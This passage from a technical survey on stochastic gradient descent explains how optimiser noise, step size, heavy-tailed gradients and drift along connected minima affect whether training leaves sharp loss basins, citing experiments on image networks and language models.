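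These copies had independent noise for most of their training. If noise regularly carried networks over barriers, the copies would have crossed different ones and ended in different basins. They ended in one connected region, which is good evidence that crossings are rare after the early epochs. A barrier on the straight line between copies that split early is weaker evidence, because a curved path might avoid it.

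Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, narrowed down the timing by making a single small change instead of altering all the later noise. They copied a network during training, disturbed the weights of one copy, and trained both on identical batches. The step size rose over the first 2% of training and then fell linearly. Changing a single weight at the very start left a large barrier between the finished networks. The same disturbances left much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through. By the halfway point, a disturbance had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to have any effect.

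Using larger batches and raising the step size more slowly at the start made networks less sensitive. These changes also reduce noise, but Kwok and colleagues gave both copies the same noise, so it cannot have caused the copies to separate. The early sensitivity comes from the descent itself, which is consistent with the weights still being above the ridges.

### Large models and AdamW

Most large language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. This changes the exit law. Take a single weight, suppose that noise dominates its gradient, and ignore the averaging of successive gradients. The typical gradient has size √(C/B), so dividing by it gives noise of the same strength everywhere and multiplies the downhill pull by √(B/C). If C equals the curvature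 h, the exponent for a barrier of height ΔL becomes

(2ΔL/√h) · (√B/η),

compared with (2ΔL/h) · (B/η) for plain SGD. Making a minimum four times as sharp at a fixed barrier height then halves the exponent instead of quartering it. Quadrupling the batch doubles the exponent instead of quadrupling it. Sharp minima would still be easier to leave, but by less, and η/B would no longer measure the strength of the noise. The shrinking of the weights adds another force, so AdamW can also come to rest at points that are not minima of L.

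Experiments on Adam have so far used image networks. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam made networks more sensitive to early disturbances than SGD did. Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks on a low-loss path between two minima and kept them close to it while training continued. Adam pushed them towards the flatter ends of the path faster than plain SGD did, but the path had no loss barrier, so this was not the kind of escape that Kramers' formula describes.

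Language models are also typically trained in a single pass over a very large collection of text, according to *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026). The model keeps meeting new text that it cannot predict perfectly, so the noise persists, whereas it vanishes when a small network fits every training image. In K2-Horizon's first phase, the loss still averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps. The theory's assumption of lasting noise therefore suits language models better than it suits small image classifiers. But a single pass also fixes the amount of training. K2-Horizon's first phase used 7.05 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or about 34 million per step. Waiting for a rare crossing would require more data or smaller batches.

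As of late 2026, no one appears to have shown that noise carries a large language model from one basin to another during pretraining with AdamW. The usual account involves a single valley. Wen (2024) conjectured in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that the loss resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Large steps make the weights bounce between the sides while they travel quickly along the river. When the step size falls, the bouncing dies down and the loss drops sharply. *Through the River* (2025) notes that several studies with different aims arrived at similar pictures, and *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) reports language-model experiments that agree with its predictions. This account explains the late drop in loss without any move between valleys, though it does not rule out the existence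 of other valleys.

There is more evidence on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, and OLMo, a more recent open model, during fine-tuning. Larger and earlier disturbances again left higher barriers between the finished copies. Longer pretraining sometimes made these models more sensitive to disturbance, though it made image networks less sensitive. Fine-tuned language models can therefore end in different basins, but in these experiments the disturbances were deliberate and the copies shared the same noise.

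The branching test of Yang and colleagues is hard to repeat at this scale, because each full-batch step would require a pass over trillions of tokens. Splitting one run into two ordinary minibatch runs takes less compute. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) does this at a constant step size, keeping the Adam-style running averages and giving the new branch the remaining data in a different order. One could test for hopping by splitting a run late in training, when the two copies would normally stay connected, and checking whether a barrier ever appears between them.

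## Drift along connected minima without crossing a barrier

Exit theory treats minima as separate points with barriers between them. A network with more weights than its training data can determine usually has connected sets of minima instead. Noise can move the weights along such a set, from sharper parts to flatter ones, without crossing a barrier.

To fit n examples with b outputs each, the weights must satisfy bn equations. With d weights, d − bn directions generally remain free. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) proves that, for squared loss and smooth networks, the weights with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension d − bn after at most a tiny change to the data. For a network with a million weights and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 images, the surface would have 500,000 dimensions.

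The theorem does not guarantee that the surface is connected, or even that it exists. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, with unlimited data, a network with more hidden units than it needs has a connected set of global minima. It also cites an example with a finite dataset in which the network has isolated global minima.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

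Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for such connections in practice. They trained ten networks of each design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from different random weights. They placed a chain of points between pairs of networks and moved each point downhill, at right angles to the chain. The loss along the curved paths this produced stayed close to its value at the ends. Two ResNets or DenseNets shared at most 70% of their mistakes on test images, so the networks were not copies of one another.

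The method is not very reliable. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of the original code, in which the highest loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network and 2.3 for an untrained one. Draxler and colleagues had warned that a single search can get stuck, and they replaced bad paths with detours through other minima. Tian and colleagues' own method moves one layer at a time slightly towards the other network, rescales that layer to restore the spread of its weights, and retrains briefly to bring the loss back down. On CIFAR-10, the highest loss on their path between two 18-layer ResNets was 0.006.

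The same approach has since worked on other kinds of network. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, joined two image generators and two small models that match pictures with captions, although a few layers stopped slightly short of the endpoint. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports ten successful searches for paths between networks trained on modular addition, with accuracy above 99.85% along the whole of each path.

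Curved paths like these might also avoid the barriers that Di Carlo, Kwok and their colleagues measured along straight lines. But a path with low loss can still have a barrier. At ε = 0.001, with noise of variance 1 in every direction, a rise in loss of 0.006 gives an exponent of 12 and an exponential factor of about 160,000. The searches also steer towards a known destination and retrain at every step, so they show that a route exists but not that SGD would take it.

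### Where the drift comes from

On a set of minima the gradient is zero, and the noise averages to zero, so one might expect the weights to wander at random. To see why they drift in a definite direction, let s be the position along the set and x the distance from it. Close to the set,

L ≈ ½h(s)x²,

where h(s) is the curvature across the valley at s. The slope across the valley is hx, and the slope along it is ½h′(s)x².

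First, noise pushes the weights off the set. If its variance across the valley is c, then

dx = −hx dt + √(εc) dW.

The gradient then pulls them back. Noise adds εc to the average of x² per unit of time, while the pull removes 2h times that average, so the two balance when the average is εc/(2h).

The return is not quite straight. On the wall of a valley that widens in one direction, the downhill slope tilts slightly towards the wider part. Pushes to the left and to the right both have this effect, because the slope along the valley depends on x² and not on x. The tilts therefore add up instead of cancelling, and the average velocity along the set is

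ds/dt = −½h′ · εc/(2h) = −(ε/4)(c/h)h′.

If the noise is proportional to the curvature, c = σ²h, the velocity is −(εσ²/4)h′, so the weights move as if by gradient descent on the curvature. If the noise is equal in all directions, c = 1, the velocity is −(ε/4)(log h)′, and the noise also makes the weights wander randomly along the set of minima.

The speed is proportional to ε, so covering a fixed distance takes about 1/ε units of time, or B/η² steps. Halving the step size quadruples the number of steps, whereas in the earlier barrier example it raised the exponential factor from 22,000 to 485 million.

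### Theorems for label noise

The cleanest results concern label noise, where SGD deliberately adds a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to the label of each example in the batch at every step. Suppose the loss is ½(f − y)² and the network fits every example before the noise is added. The gradient on an example is then ±σ∇f, and its covariance C is σ² times the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. That average is exactly the Hessian H at zero loss, so C = σ²H.

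The first result came from *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which proved that a point with zero training error attracts SGD with label noise if and only if it is a local minimum, within the zero-error set, of the average squared gradient of the network's outputs. For squared loss, this quantity is proportional to the trace of H. The analysis was local because it followed the weights for about η^(−1.6) steps, over a distance of order η^0.4, which vanishes as η shrinks.

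One experiment used 2,500 measurements to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5. Training fitted the measurements quickly with or without label noise. The test error then stayed high unless label noise was added, in which case it fell to zero over a much longer period that grew like 1/η², as expected from the drift.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis to long distances and larger steps. They proved that SGD with label noise, started near a global minimum, comes close to an approximate stationary point of L + εσ²R, where

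R = −(1/2η) Σ log(1 − ηhᵢ/2)

and the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/η. For small η, R is a quarter of the trace, which agrees with the velocity derived above. Larger steps penalize high curvature more heavily: the penalty on an eigenvalue with ηhᵢ = 1 is 39% higher than the trace alone implies, and at ηhᵢ = 1.9 it is about three times as high. A stationary point need not be the flattest minimum, so the word "global" in their title refers to the training loss and not to flatness.

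Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, found the limiting motion for any noise covariance. They let η go to zero while running SGD for T/η² steps, and assumed that the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank. Under label noise, the limit is a deterministic flow that lowers the trace of H. Under equal noise, it is a random walk on the surface with a drift that lowers the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. (Their corollary for equal noise prints a factor of ½ in the drift, but their general formula gives ¼, as in the derivation above.)

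They also showed that the drift can improve generalization. They used a linear model with d coefficients, only κ of which are non-zero in the true rule, and wrote each coefficient as u² − v². Lowering the trace then amounts to lowering the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, a standard way to find sparse solutions. SGD with label noise needs about κ log d examples, while plain gradient descent from very large initial weights needs about d. Gradient descent from small initial weights also tends towards sparse solutions in this model, so the advantage of label noise is smaller than it sounds.

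Adam also drifts near a set of minima, but according to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) it lowers a different measure of curvature than SGD does.

### A loss with two weights

The loss L = ½(ab − 1)² has two weights and a single condition to satisfy. Its minima are the points with ab = 1, which form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. On either curve the Hessian is

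| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | a² |

Its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and its trace is a² + b², so the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve. On the branch where a and b are positive, a² + b² is smallest at a = b = 1, where it equals 2.

Now add label noise, so that the target at each step is 1 + δ with δ = ±σ. Writing r = ab − 1 − δ for the error, one step of SGD is

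a → a − ηrb, b → b − ηra.

If we square both new values and subtract, the terms containing 2ηrab cancel, and

a² − b² → (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

This is exact, so every step with a non-zero error brings a² and b² slightly closer together, whatever the sign of the error. Near the curve, the squared error r² is about σ², so the gap shrinks by a factor of e in roughly 1/(η²σ²) steps. The table shows the weights starting from a = 2 and b = 0.5, with η = 0.01 and σ = 1, ignoring the small fluctuations of ab around 1.

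| Steps | a | b | Curvature a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 2.43 |
| 20,000 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 2.06 |
| 30,000 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 2.01 |

The product ab, which is all the model computes, stays close to 1 throughout.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a general law of this kind. It applies whenever multiplying one group of weights by a factor and dividing another by the same factor leaves the loss on every example unchanged. In their simulation of a two-weight model on data with noisy labels, the difference between the squared weights stayed constant under noiseless descent, decayed to zero under SGD and grew without limit under equal noise.

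The last result is consistent with the drift that Li and colleagues found for equal noise. That drift also points towards a = b, but it is too weak to keep the weights near a = b. It gives a density along the curve proportional to 1/√(a² + b²), whose integral is infinite, so the weights keep spreading.

SGD does not always settle at the flattest point either. The drift lowers the trace of H only if the noise is proportional to H, and label noise that is uneven across outputs does not meet this condition. *Learning the identity* (2026) trained two-layer linear networks to reproduce a two-dimensional input, with label noise of variance q on one output and 2 − q on the other. The trace is smallest when neither layer stretches or shrinks its input. At q = 0.0001, theory predicts that the first layer shrinks one direction to a tenth and the second stretches it tenfold. The trained networks settled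 near the predicted values for each positive q tested. With q = 0, no finite resting point exists.

### When the noise runs out

Under squared loss, ordinary minibatch noise vanishes once the network fits every example exactly, as in the model of Mori and colleagues, so the drift stops wherever the weights are. Some drift could still occur before the errors reach zero, but in the two-weight example with a clean label, an initial error of 1 shrinks so quickly that a² − b² changes by well under 1% at η = 0.01. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, reached a similar conclusion for general losses. As the step size goes to zero, label noise and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) move the weights along the zero-loss set on two different time scales, while minibatch noise does not move them on either.

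SGD noise can persist even when no one adds noise to the labels. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with the label y + σ and once with y − σ. No network can fit both copies. Contradictory labels in real data and text that a language model cannot predict have a similar effect. The loss never reaches zero in these cases, and the theorems for label noise apply to them only by analogy.

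The drift may be slow even when the noise lasts. In the two-weight example with σ = 1 and independent label errors in batches of 128, shrinking the gap by a factor of e takes 12,800 steps at η = 0.1 and 1.28 million at η = 0.01. An ordinary training run is much longer than 12,800 steps, so drift is a more plausible source of flatness than a rare exit over a high barrier, provided the noise lasts.

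### Degenerate minima and singular learning theory

Li and colleagues assume that the Hessian has the same rank everywhere on the set of minima. This assumption fails where pieces of the set cross or where the curvature across the valley falls to zero. For example, L = ½x⁴y² is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, the loss grows like y² with distance from the x-axis but only like x⁴ with distance from the y-axis.

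Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, measures this difference with the learning coefficient λ. Near a given minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within t of the minimum loss shrinks roughly like t^λ as t goes to zero, so a smaller λ means more of the nearby weights fit almost as well. In the example, λ is ½ on the x-axis and ¼ on the y-axis. An ordinary minimum with k curved directions has λ = k/2, however sharp it is.

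In a Bayesian posterior, the probability of each set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average log loss. Only weights with a loss within about 1/n of the minimum matter, so the total probability near a minimum is about n^(−λ). With 10,000 examples, the region with λ = ¼ therefore becomes 10 times more probable relative to the one with λ = ½. The posterior concentrates on the most degenerate minima, which in this theory also provably have the lowest Bayesian generalization error among minima with equal loss.

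*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) left open whether SGD shares this preference. For equal noise, we have good reason to expect it, because the long-run density exp(−2L/ε) has the same form as the posterior, with 2/ε in place of n. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studied how the weights reach the preferred minima. In the example, the curvature across the x-axis is h = x⁴, so the drift along the axis is −ε/x, a pull toward the origin that becomes infinitely strong there. The weights reach the origin, switch to the y-axis and never return to the x-axis.

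Larsson extends this picture to any analytic loss (one that a power series describes around every point) and expects the weights to pass from less degenerate parts of the set to more degenerate ones and stay there. Larsson derives the candidate motion on each part but does not prove that the full process converges to it. The result covers only equal noise.

When the noise follows the Hessian, as label noise does, the drift along the x-axis is −εσ²x³, which shrinks near the origin instead of growing. Moving from x = 0.1 to x = 0.01 takes about 100 times as long as moving from 1 to 0.1, and the weights never reach the origin. On the y-axis, the gradient of the output x²y is zero, so there is no noise and the weights do not move.

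*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, demonstrates both effects. It trained two-weight models on random labels, so reaching the minimum loss did not by itself remove the noise. On the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², SGD zigzagged along the line w₁ = 0 towards the origin, the most degenerate point, and slowed down as it approached. With w₁⁴ in place of w₁², the loss has no curvature in any direction at points on the line, and 1,000 runs stayed spread out along it for 5,000 steps, even though no barrier blocked their way. The Bayesian posterior concentrated at the origin in both cases.

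In a further test with one weight, almost all of 10,000 runs moved from an ordinary minimum to a degenerate one within 500 steps. This is little evidence that weak noise favors degenerate minima, because the step size times the curvature at the ordinary minimum was about 1.7. That is close to 2, the value above which gradient descent leaves a minimum even without noise.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a compromise in which SGD settles into a modified Bayesian posterior that gives more weight to regions it can easily reach. This fits the idea that some degenerate minima are hard to reach. But their derivation assumes large batches and replaces the noise late in training with noise of equal strength in every direction. SGD sticks because its noise disappears in exactly the directions where the loss is flat, and the derivation leaves this out.

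## Heavy-tailed noise and large step sizes

Kramers' formula assumes that a long run of small kicks carries the weights out of a basin. This assumption can fail if the noise occasionally produces a kick large enough to carry the weights over the barrier in one step, or if the step size is too large for the weights to settle at the minimum. In both cases, the weights can leave far sooner than the formula predicts, and the height of the barrier matters little.

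### Leaving in one jump

Noise has a heavy tail if the probability of a kick larger than z falls as z^(−α), where α is called the tail index. A smaller α makes extreme kicks more likely. At α = 1.5, a kick ten times as large is about 1/32 as likely. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so the covariance C in the earlier formulas does not exist.

Suppose a single weight sits at a minimum and the nearest edge of the basin is a distance r away. Each step moves the weight by η times the noise, so a kick larger than r/η takes it over the edge in one step. Such a kick has a probability of about (η/r)^α, so the mean exit time is about (r/η)^α steps. With r = 1 and α = 1.5, that is 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 and about 32,000 at η = 0.001. Under Gaussian noise, the exit time would grow exponentially in 1/η. Under heavy-tailed noise, the height of the barrier does not affect the exit time because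 the gradient has only one step to pull the weight back.

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) used this theory in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* to explain why SGD finds wide minima. If the minima of two valleys lie at distances r₁ and r₂ from the hilltop between them, then in the long run SGD spends (r₂/r₁)^α times as long in the second valley as in the first. At α = 1.5, a valley twice as wide gets 2.8 times as much of the time, however deep the other one is. This bias is mild and does not grow as η shrinks, and it favors width rather than low curvature.

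### Clipped jumps

Clipping, a common safeguard in training, caps the length of each step at a fixed b. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, proved that clipping can turn the mild preference into a nearly absolute one. With a single weight, leaving a basin takes J jumps, where J is r/b rounded up. With many weights, J is the smallest number of capped jumps that can lead out of the basin, with gradient descent between jumps.

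The exit time follows from a short calculation. A large jump has a probability of order η^α per step. Gradient descent then needs about 1/η steps to bring the weights back, and the next jump must come before it does. The probability of that is of order η^α · (1/η) = η^(α−1). Each jump after the first adds such a factor, so the exit time is of order

1/η^(J(α−1)+1) steps.

The table applies this to α = 1.4 and b = 0.5, ignoring constant factors.

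| Distance to the edge | Jumps needed | Steps at η = 0.05 | Steps at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 66 | 16,000 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 220 | 250,000 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 730 | 4.0 million |

As η goes to zero, these exit times move further apart, and Wang and Rhee prove that the share of time spent near minima with the largest J tends to one. The proof requires that the noise can push the iterate in every direction and that the easiest exits connect all the basins. If they connect only some basins, a similar result holds within each connected group. The separation is weaker at practical step sizes. In this example, each extra jump multiplies the exit time by only about 3.3 at η = 0.05.

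Wang and Rhee ran SGD on a one-weight loss with four minima, two in narrow basins about 0.2 from the nearest edge and two in wide basins about 0.6 from it. They used α = 1.2 and η = 0.001, started in a narrow basin and ran SGD ten times for ten million steps. With steps capped at 0.5, SGD spent almost all its time in the two wide basins. Without a cap it kept visiting all four, and under Gaussian noise it stayed in the narrow basin where it started. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), a forerunner of this work, varied the cap for a basin whose edge was about 0.6 from the start. Leaving the basin took one jump without a cap, two with a cap of 0.5 and three with a cap of 0.28.

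The theorem keeps b fixed while η shrinks. Ordinary gradient clipping instead caps the gradient at c, so the longest step is ηc, which shrinks with η. If r = 1, c = 1 and η = 0.01, a single weight needs at least 100 steps to reach the edge. Exits then again require a long run of kicks, and the exit time grows exponentially in 1/η.

The network experiments also needed artificial noise, so Wang and Rhee multiplied the minibatch noise by a heavy-tailed random number with α = 1.4 and clipped the result. This raised test accuracy from 74.5% to 76.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.9% to 88.3% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, the average change in loss under small random changes to the weights also fell from 0.041 to 0.002. Part of the gain could come from the last 5,000 steps, when these runs switched to large batches without the added noise. Clipping ordinary small-batch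 SGD changed accuracy by less than 0.6 points on every task. Wang and Rhee explain that clipping has little effect when no single step is large, which suggests that ordinary minibatch noise rarely produced big jumps in these networks.

### Is minibatch noise heavy-tailed?

Şimşekli and colleagues estimated α for networks trained on images. At a given point in training, they computed the noise of each minibatch, pooled the values across all weights and minibatches, and fitted a single tail index. The fit uses the fact that a sum of K independent values from a stable heavy-tailed distribution is typically K^(1/α) times as large as one value, compared with √K times for Gaussian values. They found an index of 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.1 for well-performing convolutional ones.

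Pooling the weights assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every coordinate. Xie and colleagues objected that Gaussian noise with a different variance for each weight can look heavy-tailed when pooled. Suppose the noise on every weight is Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 for one weight in a hundred and 0.01 for the rest. If the pooled values are randomly ordered, a sum of 1,000 of them has a magnitude of roughly 3, mostly because of the few noisy weights, while a typical single value has a magnitude of about 0.01. The estimator then gives an index of about 1.2, even though no weight has heavy-tailed noise.

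The same problem affects their finding about batch size. The index hardly changed as the batches grew. Şimşekli and colleagues took this as evidence against Gaussian noise, because averaging many examples with finite variance should make the noise more Gaussian. But if the noise is Gaussian with unequal variances, a larger batch shrinks all the variances by the same factor, so the pooled list keeps its shape and the index stays the same.

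Xie and colleagues instead compared the noise across minibatches. For a three-layer network on handwritten digits, the lengths of the noise vectors looked like those of Gaussian noise, and they report similar results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. This held for batch sizes above 16, but they left open whether it holds for batch sizes near 1. A histogram can also miss extreme noise values too rare to appear in the sample, which are the ones that would cause a jump.

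Later studies of image networks mostly agree with them. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) tested the noise on individual weights and found that most of it was consistent with a Gaussian. It also points out that fitting a stable distribution assumes infinite variance instead of testing for it. *Momentum Does Not Reduce Stochastic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) collected 3,000 noise vectors from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and found light tails, though the vectors came from SGD with momentum, which averages successive gradients.

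Language models may be different. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) sampled a small language model's noise across minibatches and reported heavy tails, although it estimated the tail index with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) found noise consistent with an index of about 1.5 in a 70-million-weight model, even though each batch contained about a million tokens. Imbalanced data could be the reason, since Wang and Rhee list it among the known sources of heavy tails and most distinct words in a text are rare.

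Heavy-tailed gradients do not necessarily cause long jumps. Adam's rescaling limits the length of jumps. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes Muon, a newer optimizer for language models that gives each weight matrix an update of fixed size. A finite training set also has finitely many batches, so the noise at any given weights has a maximum and can follow a power law only over a limited range. As η shrinks, even the largest jump eventually becomes too short to reach the edge of the basin.

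### Minima that are too sharp for the step size

A large step size can drive the weights away from a minimum without any noise. Near a minimum with curvature h, gradient descent turns a displacement x into

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x.

The displacement shrinks if |1 − ηh| is below 1, which means h < 2/η. If the curvature is higher, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With many weights, the same limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At η = 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum with curvature above 20.

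Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, extended this to SGD. For minima where the network fits every training example exactly, they asked whether a tiny displacement grows. With one weight, let aᵢ be the curvature of the loss on example i, a the average of these curvatures and s their standard deviation, which Wu and colleagues call the non-uniformity. A step on one example multiplies x by 1 − ηaᵢ, so the average of x² changes by the factor

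(1 − ηa)² + η²s².

The minimum is linearly stable if this factor is at most 1. For batches of size B from N examples, s² is multiplied by (N − B)/(B(N − 1)), which is close to 1/B when N is large.

Take η = 0.5, a = 1 and B = 1 with a large dataset. The condition becomes 0.25 + 0.25s² ≤ 1, so s can be at most √3, or about 1.73. Gradient descent is stable here, since its limit on the curvature is 4, and it halves the displacement at every step. If a quarter of the examples have curvature 4 and the rest have curvature 0, s is exactly √3, and each SGD step either flips the sign of x or leaves it unchanged. If a fifth of the examples have curvature 5 and the rest have curvature 0, the average is still 1, but s rises to 2. On average, one step in five then multiplies x by −1.5, the others leave it unchanged, and SGD moves away from the minimum. Batches of four examples would raise the limit on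 s to about 3.5 and make this minimum stable.

For models with many weights, Wu and colleagues used two simpler limits: sharpness of at most 2/η and non-uniformity of at most about √B/η. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derived a limit of 2/η on the trace of the Hessian, whatever the size of the model. This is much stricter than the limit for gradient descent, which would allow a thousand eigenvalues of nearly 2/η each. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) connects the same kind of stability to how smoothly a network responds to its inputs.

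### Fast exits without a ranking

Gradient descent can leave an unstable minimum without a rare event. With curvature h = 5 and step size η = 0.5, it multiplies the displacement by −1.5 at every step, so the displacement grows from one millionth to 1 in about 34 steps. If the parabolic valley is ten times as wide with the same curvature, its walls are a hundred times as high, but escape takes only about six more steps. The escape time grows with the logarithm of the distance or the height, whereas under weak equal noise a barrier a hundred times as high multiplies the exponent in the escape time by a hundred.

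Wu and colleagues tested this on a network trained with full batches at η = 0.1 on images of clothing, some with random labels. The solution had a sharpness of 19.9, just under the limit of 20, and a non-uniformity of 51.7. The limit on non-uniformity is about 20 for batches of 4 and at least 100 for batches of 100. As predicted, SGD left the solution within a few steps when they switched to batches of 4, and stayed when they switched to batches of 100. Full-batch gradient descent also left when they raised the step size to 0.3. Test accuracy rose from 71.4% at the starting solution to 72.4% with batches of 4 and 72.7% with full batches at the larger step size, so gradient descent did just as well without minibatch noise.

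Doubling both η and B leaves ε = η/B unchanged but halves the limit on sharpness, so these results do not fit a theory in which only ε matters.

However, stability only rules out some minima. It doesn't make SGD favor a curvature of 1 over 19 when the limit is 20. Full-batch training usually ended close to the limit. The table shows the average sharpness Wu and colleagues measured for two networks, each trained on 1,000 images.

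| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Smaller batches gave flatter solutions, which the limit on non-uniformity does not explain by itself. But Wu and colleagues observed that non-uniformity was roughly proportional to sharpness across their networks, so excluding minima with high non-uniformity also excluded most of the sharp ones. They did not derive this proportionality from the theory. The analysis also relies on a quadratic approximation. They used the squared loss because this approximation is poor for the cross-entropy loss, whose curvature vanishes as the fit becomes perfect.

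### How large steps create heavy tails

The condition on the average of x² can also be misleading, because a few extreme runs can dominate an average. Suppose η is still 0.5, but a tenth of the examples have curvature 7 and the rest have curvature 1/3. Again a = 1 and s = 2, and the average of x² grows by 25% per step. But a step multiplies x by −2.5 one time in ten and by 0.83 otherwise, so in a typical run |x| shrinks by about 7% per step. Almost every run converges to this minimum, even though the minimum fails the condition. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a different criterion, which in this one-weight case requires the average of log|1 − ηaᵢ| to be negative.

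If some ordinary noise persists at such a minimum, the weights never quite settle, and their distribution develops a heavy tail. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) calls this the Kesten mechanism. Each step multiplies x by a random factor, and occasional runs of large factors create a power law even if the added noise is Gaussian. The tail index is the power κ for which the average of |1 − ηaᵢ|^κ equals 1. In the example κ = 1, so the variance is infinite. At half the step size, every factor is below 1 in absolute value and the power law disappears.

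Heavy tails in the weights do not imply heavy-tailed gradient noise. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) confirmed that the weights have heavy tails in the simple models it studied, but found that stable distributions greatly exaggerate how heavy the tails are, while a t-distribution fits well. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), which predicts the average and spread of the weights during training, found that its predictions of the spread became less accurate as the tails grew heavier.

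### The edge of stability

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that, during full-batch training, the sharpness typically rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss goes up and down but keeps falling over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. The rise in sharpness explains why gradient descent ends near 2/η. Wu and colleagues had earlier suggested that it ends there because sharp minima are more common than flat ones.

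Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, describe the mechanism that keeps the sharpness there, which Damian and colleagues identified in 2023. Let S be the sharpness and x the displacement along the sharpest direction. In one step,

x → (1 − ηS)x and S → S + η(p − ½qx²),

where p is the rate at which training raises the sharpness, and q is the squared slope of the sharpness across the landscape. When S exceeds 2/η, x swings back and forth more and more widely. Once x² exceeds 2p/q, the swings lower the sharpness, S falls below 2/η and the swings die down. They do this through the same tilt of the valley walls that causes drift along connected minima, except that here the step size drives the swings instead of noise. The weights can thus move to a flatter region without crossing a barrier.

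With minibatches, the sharpness settles below 2/η, and further below for smaller batches. Liao and colleagues explain this by adding noise of variance v along the sharpest direction. The sharpness stays constant on average only if x² averages 2p/q. Since the noise supplies part of that motion, the swings must be slightly damped, which requires S to be below 2/η. Balancing the two effects gives

S ≈ 2/η − ηqv/(4p).

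The variance v is proportional to 1/B, so halving the batch doubles the gap if p and q stay the same. For example, if batches of 64 lower the sharpness from 200 to 190, batches of 32 should lower it to 180. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement for three types of network on CIFAR-10. The formula treats x and S as independent and applies only while p is positive. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that the sharpness rises to the edge only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the step size allows the increase.

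This gives another explanation for the finding of Keskar and colleagues that small batches lead to flatter solutions. The stronger noise from small batches limits sharpness throughout training, so SGD can reach a flat solution without first falling into a sharp basin and escaping it. The experiments that found few crossings after the early epochs fit this explanation better than one based on rare escapes.

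The diffusion model of SGD cannot reproduce this behaviour, because without noise it reduces to continuous descent, which never overshoots. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes a continuous model of full-batch training that reproduces the loss spikes and oscillations in sharpness.

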